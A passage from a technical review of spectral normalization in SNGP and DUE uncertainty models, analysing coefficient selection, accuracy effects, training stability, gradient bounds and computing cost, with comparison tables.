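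Imprecision should instead mean that convolutions work with smaller coefficients, because power iteration never overestimates a norm, so an inaccurate estimate makes the real cap looser than the nominal one. The number of capped layers may matter more than their type. Liu and colleagues cap more than 20 convolutions in sequence in the Wide ResNet, whereas in BERT they cap a single dense layer on top of a pre-trained network. Their DNA network doesn't fit the recommendation either, because they report a coefficient of 10 for the whole network, including its normalized dense layer.

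The DNA value may reflect a different selection rule. Liu and colleagues report choosing the coefficient by negative log-likelihood on validation data, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the correct labels. This rule does not favor small values, so it selects a looser cap if that improves the likelihood even slightly, regardless of the effect on distances.

For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest coefficient that did not significantly affect accuracy, which was about 3 on CIFAR-10. They set aside 20% of the training images for tuning, then trained the final model on all of them. The tuning used no unfamiliar images, which is right because a real system can't be tuned in advance on the unfamiliar images it will meet. But accuracy on familiar images therefore determines how strong the protection against collapse will be.

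The rule also tends to select a cap that has little effect. If accuracy stays flat at large coefficients and starts to fall only when the coefficient drops below 3, the rule selects 3. Some layers may still reach the cap at that value, because rescaling a convolution in front of a batch normalization layer barely changes what the network computes. But a coefficient of 3 is well outside the range in which the proof holds.

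The word "significantly" also makes the choice depend on the number of training runs. With five runs per setting and a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as in DUE's CIFAR-10 results, a standard test can detect a difference of about 0.13 points. More runs would make smaller losses detectable, so the same rule might select a larger coefficient, which would weaken the constraint further.

### Accuracy at the chosen coefficient

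The 2022 SNGP study gives the clearest measurement of how spectral normalization affects accuracy, because it tests each output layer with and without normalization. The table shows accuracy on clean and corrupted test images, with c = 6 throughout.

| Dataset | Softmax, off | Softmax, on | Gaussian process, off | Gaussian process, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
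| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 79.0% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 80.4% | 80.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.2% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 40.5% | 40.6% | 41.3% | 41.1% |

On these networks, switching on spectral normalization with a coefficient of 6 changes no entry by more than 0.2 points, and gains are more common than losses. The gradient penalty with the same Gaussian-process output gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-100, at 79.7%.

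DUE's comparison on CIFAR-10 shows a larger drop in accuracy, but spectral normalization may not be the only cause. A standard Wide ResNet reached 96.2%, SNGP 96.0% and DUE 95.6%, so DUE made about 16% more errors than the standard network. SNGP and DUE also replace the softmax output with a Gaussian process, and DUE trains with a different objective and caps its batch normalization layers. The table includes neither a spectrally normalized network with a softmax output nor DUE without spectral normalization, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

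Too few reference points in DUE's Gaussian process can't explain the 0.6-point accuracy gap, because accuracy stayed between 95.35% and 95.56% when van Amersfoort and colleagues varied the number of points from 10 to 1,000. They also chose the spectral normalization coefficient so that it would not significantly affect accuracy, yet the gap is many times the standard error. If they chose it by comparing versions of DUE that differed only in the coefficient, most of the loss must come from the new output layer and its training objective.

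The largest loss of accuracy in the SNGP study occurs in text classification, where the cap is below 1. Normalizing the dense layer on top of BERT at c = 0.95 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with a softmax output, increasing errors by almost a third, but raised it by 0.7 points with a Gaussian-process output. Capping a single layer can therefore affect accuracy, and the effect depends on the output layer that follows.

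These results don't measure the drawbacks of constraining a whole transformer, because Liu and colleagues left BERT's transformer layers unconstrained, as Schäfer and colleagues did with their vision transformer in 2026. Leaving a pre-trained network unchanged keeps its accuracy but doesn't fix any collapse inside it.

### Training stability

Spectral normalization can itself cause instability. Liu and colleagues and van Amersfoort and colleagues both found one power iteration per step sufficient, but the resulting norm estimate can lag when the weights change quickly. Suppose a layer with c = 0.9 has singular values 0.9 and 0.5, and the stored vector points along the first direction except for a component of 0.01 in the second. A large optimizer step then raises the second singular value to 2. If the weights otherwise stay fixed, the estimates after the next four iterations are 0.90, 0.99,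 1.64 and 1.98. For the first two steps, the rule barely shrinks the matrix, although its norm is more than twice the limit. Once the estimate catches up, the rule shrinks the whole matrix, and the first singular value drops from 0.9 to about 0.4 even though it was already within the limit. Smaller optimizer steps make such jumps rarer.

**Learning rate.** When a convolution feeds directly into a batch normalization layer, halving the convolution's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but doubles the gradient, so the same learning rate changes the weights by four times as much relative to their size. A cap that reduces the convolution's norm from 6 to 3 therefore has the same effect on that layer as a learning rate four times as high. This may be one reason SNGP worked better with learning rates of 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on CIFAR-100 than with the original Wide ResNet's 0.1.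 Liu and colleagues report the change without explaining it, and the new output layer could also be responsible. Van Amersfoort and colleagues kept the original learning rate for DUE and needed no further tuning.

Like the cap, weight decay limits the largest singular value, because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With DUE's initial settings (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005), decay alone would halve the weights about every 1,400 steps, or three and a half epochs. The gradients counteract this decay, so the norms don't collapse. But the cap takes effect only where the gradients increase the largest singular value faster than weight decay reduces it, which is another reason to suspect that a coefficient of 3 or 6 is often inactive.

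DUE also caps the Lipschitz constant of its batch normalization layers. The channel with the largest scaling factor sets a layer's constant, so a poor variance estimate for one channel can affect all the others. For example, if that channel has weight 0.6 and variance 0.04, the constant is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If one unusual batch had a variance of 0.01 and the layer used that value directly, the constant would jump to 6 and the cap would halve the weights of every channel. Van Amersfoort and colleagues identify the noisy variance estimate as a possible source of instability and average it with a momentum of 0.99, so the unusual batch raises the constant only to 3.01. But the average then takes roughly a hundred steps to follow a real change in the features.

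Removing batch normalization avoids its interactions with spectral normalization, but it also removes the layer that made deep image networks easy to train, as the results of Wang and colleagues illustrate. Smith and colleagues found that networks that keep the layer but cap its Lipschitz constant at 1 are also difficult to train.

**Gradients.** Contractive branches don't make gradients vanish in a deep residual network. During backpropagation, each block multiplies the gradient's length by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, the same limits that apply to distances. For 12 blocks, the total factor is between 0.28 and 3.1 with α = 0.1, and between 10⁻¹² and about 2,200 with α = 0.9. A smaller α therefore makes the gradient between blocks more predictable.

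The weights inside a branch can still learn slowly. In a branch with three layers, the gradient passes through the third and second layers to reach the first, and each multiplies the gradient's length by at most the cap c. The gradient therefore keeps at most 81% of its length at c = 0.9, and at most 9% at c = 0.3. A strict cap limits what a branch can compute and how quickly its early layers can change. Without skip connections, this loss would build up over the whole network, and 24 layers with c = 0.5 would shrink the gradient by a factor of at least 16 million.

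### Computing time

Each power iteration takes one convolution and one transposed convolution per layer, applied to a single array the size of one image's features, whatever the batch size. An ordinary training step takes about three operations of this size per image: the forward pass, the gradient with respect to the layer's input and the gradient with respect to its weights. A batch of 128 images therefore takes about 384 operations per layer, and the two extra operations add about 0.5%. The rescaled weights are fixed after training, so prediction needs no power iteration.

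Liu and colleagues state that the compute needed for power iteration is proportional to the sum of the layer widths. This is too low for dense layers, because multiplying a vector by a 128 × 128 matrix takes 16,384 multiplications, not 128. The compute is instead proportional to the number of weights. It still doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion that the method scales well.

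Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 1 minute 47 seconds per epoch for DUE on one graphics card, against 1 minute 43 seconds for a standard Wide ResNet. The difference is about 4%, slightly more than the 3% they state, and includes the time spent on the Gaussian process. Over 200 epochs, it increases training time from about 5 hours 43 minutes to 5 hours 57 minutes.

Tuning and longer training add more compute than the power iterations. SNGP trained for 250 epochs, 25% more than the original Wide ResNet's 200, though the extra epochs may not be due to normalization. Choosing the normalization coefficient takes even more compute. A search that trains one unconstrained network and then tries 0.9, 1, 2 and 3 would take about 30 hours at DUE's speed, as long as training an ensemble of five. The search happens only once, whereas an ensemble also needs five passes for every prediction.

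With many classes, the output layer is the larger concern. On ImageNet, SNGP's Gaussian process would have to store about a billion entries if each of the 1,000 classes had its own covariance matrix. Liu and colleagues instead use one shared matrix that gives an upper bound on the uncertainty for every class.

Replacing spectral normalization with a tighter certificate increases the number of parameters. For a branch with L hidden layers of width d, Wang and colleagues count 2Ld² parameters with spectral normalization and (3L + 1)d² + Ld with BiLipNet. BiLipNet therefore has about twice as many parameters when there is one hidden layer, and the ratio approaches their figure of 1.5 only for deep branches.

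### Coefficients, guarantees and costs

The table combines these results. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and "guarantee" refers to the network as its designers trained it, without the repairs that could restore a lower bound.

| Coefficient | Network | Guarantee that survives | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.95 | SNGP on CIFAR, no batch normalization | Both bounds for the residual components, if the true norms respect the cap | CIFAR-10 accuracy of 62.7% to 76.7%, with a narrower network |
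| 0.95 | SNGP on CIFAR-100, with batch normalization | No lower bound; upper bound finite but uncapped | Accuracy of 72.3%, with a narrower network |
| 0.95 | DUE's small dense network for health records | Both bounds for the residual blocks, but no lower bound for the first layer | None visible; lower error than an ensemble |
| 0.95 | One dense layer on top of BERT | Upper bound for that layer only | −1.1 with softmax, +0.7 with a Gaussian process |
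| 3 | DUE on CIFAR-10, batch normalization also capped | Upper bound for the whole network, but very loose; no lower bound | −0.6, including the new output layer; about 4% more time per epoch |
| 6 | SNGP on CIFAR and ImageNet | Upper bound for each convolution, if the estimate is accurate; no lower bound | −0.1 to +0.2 on clean images |
| 10 | SNGP on DNA sequences, no skip connections | Upper bound only | None; +1.2 with softmax, +0.5 with a Gaussian process |
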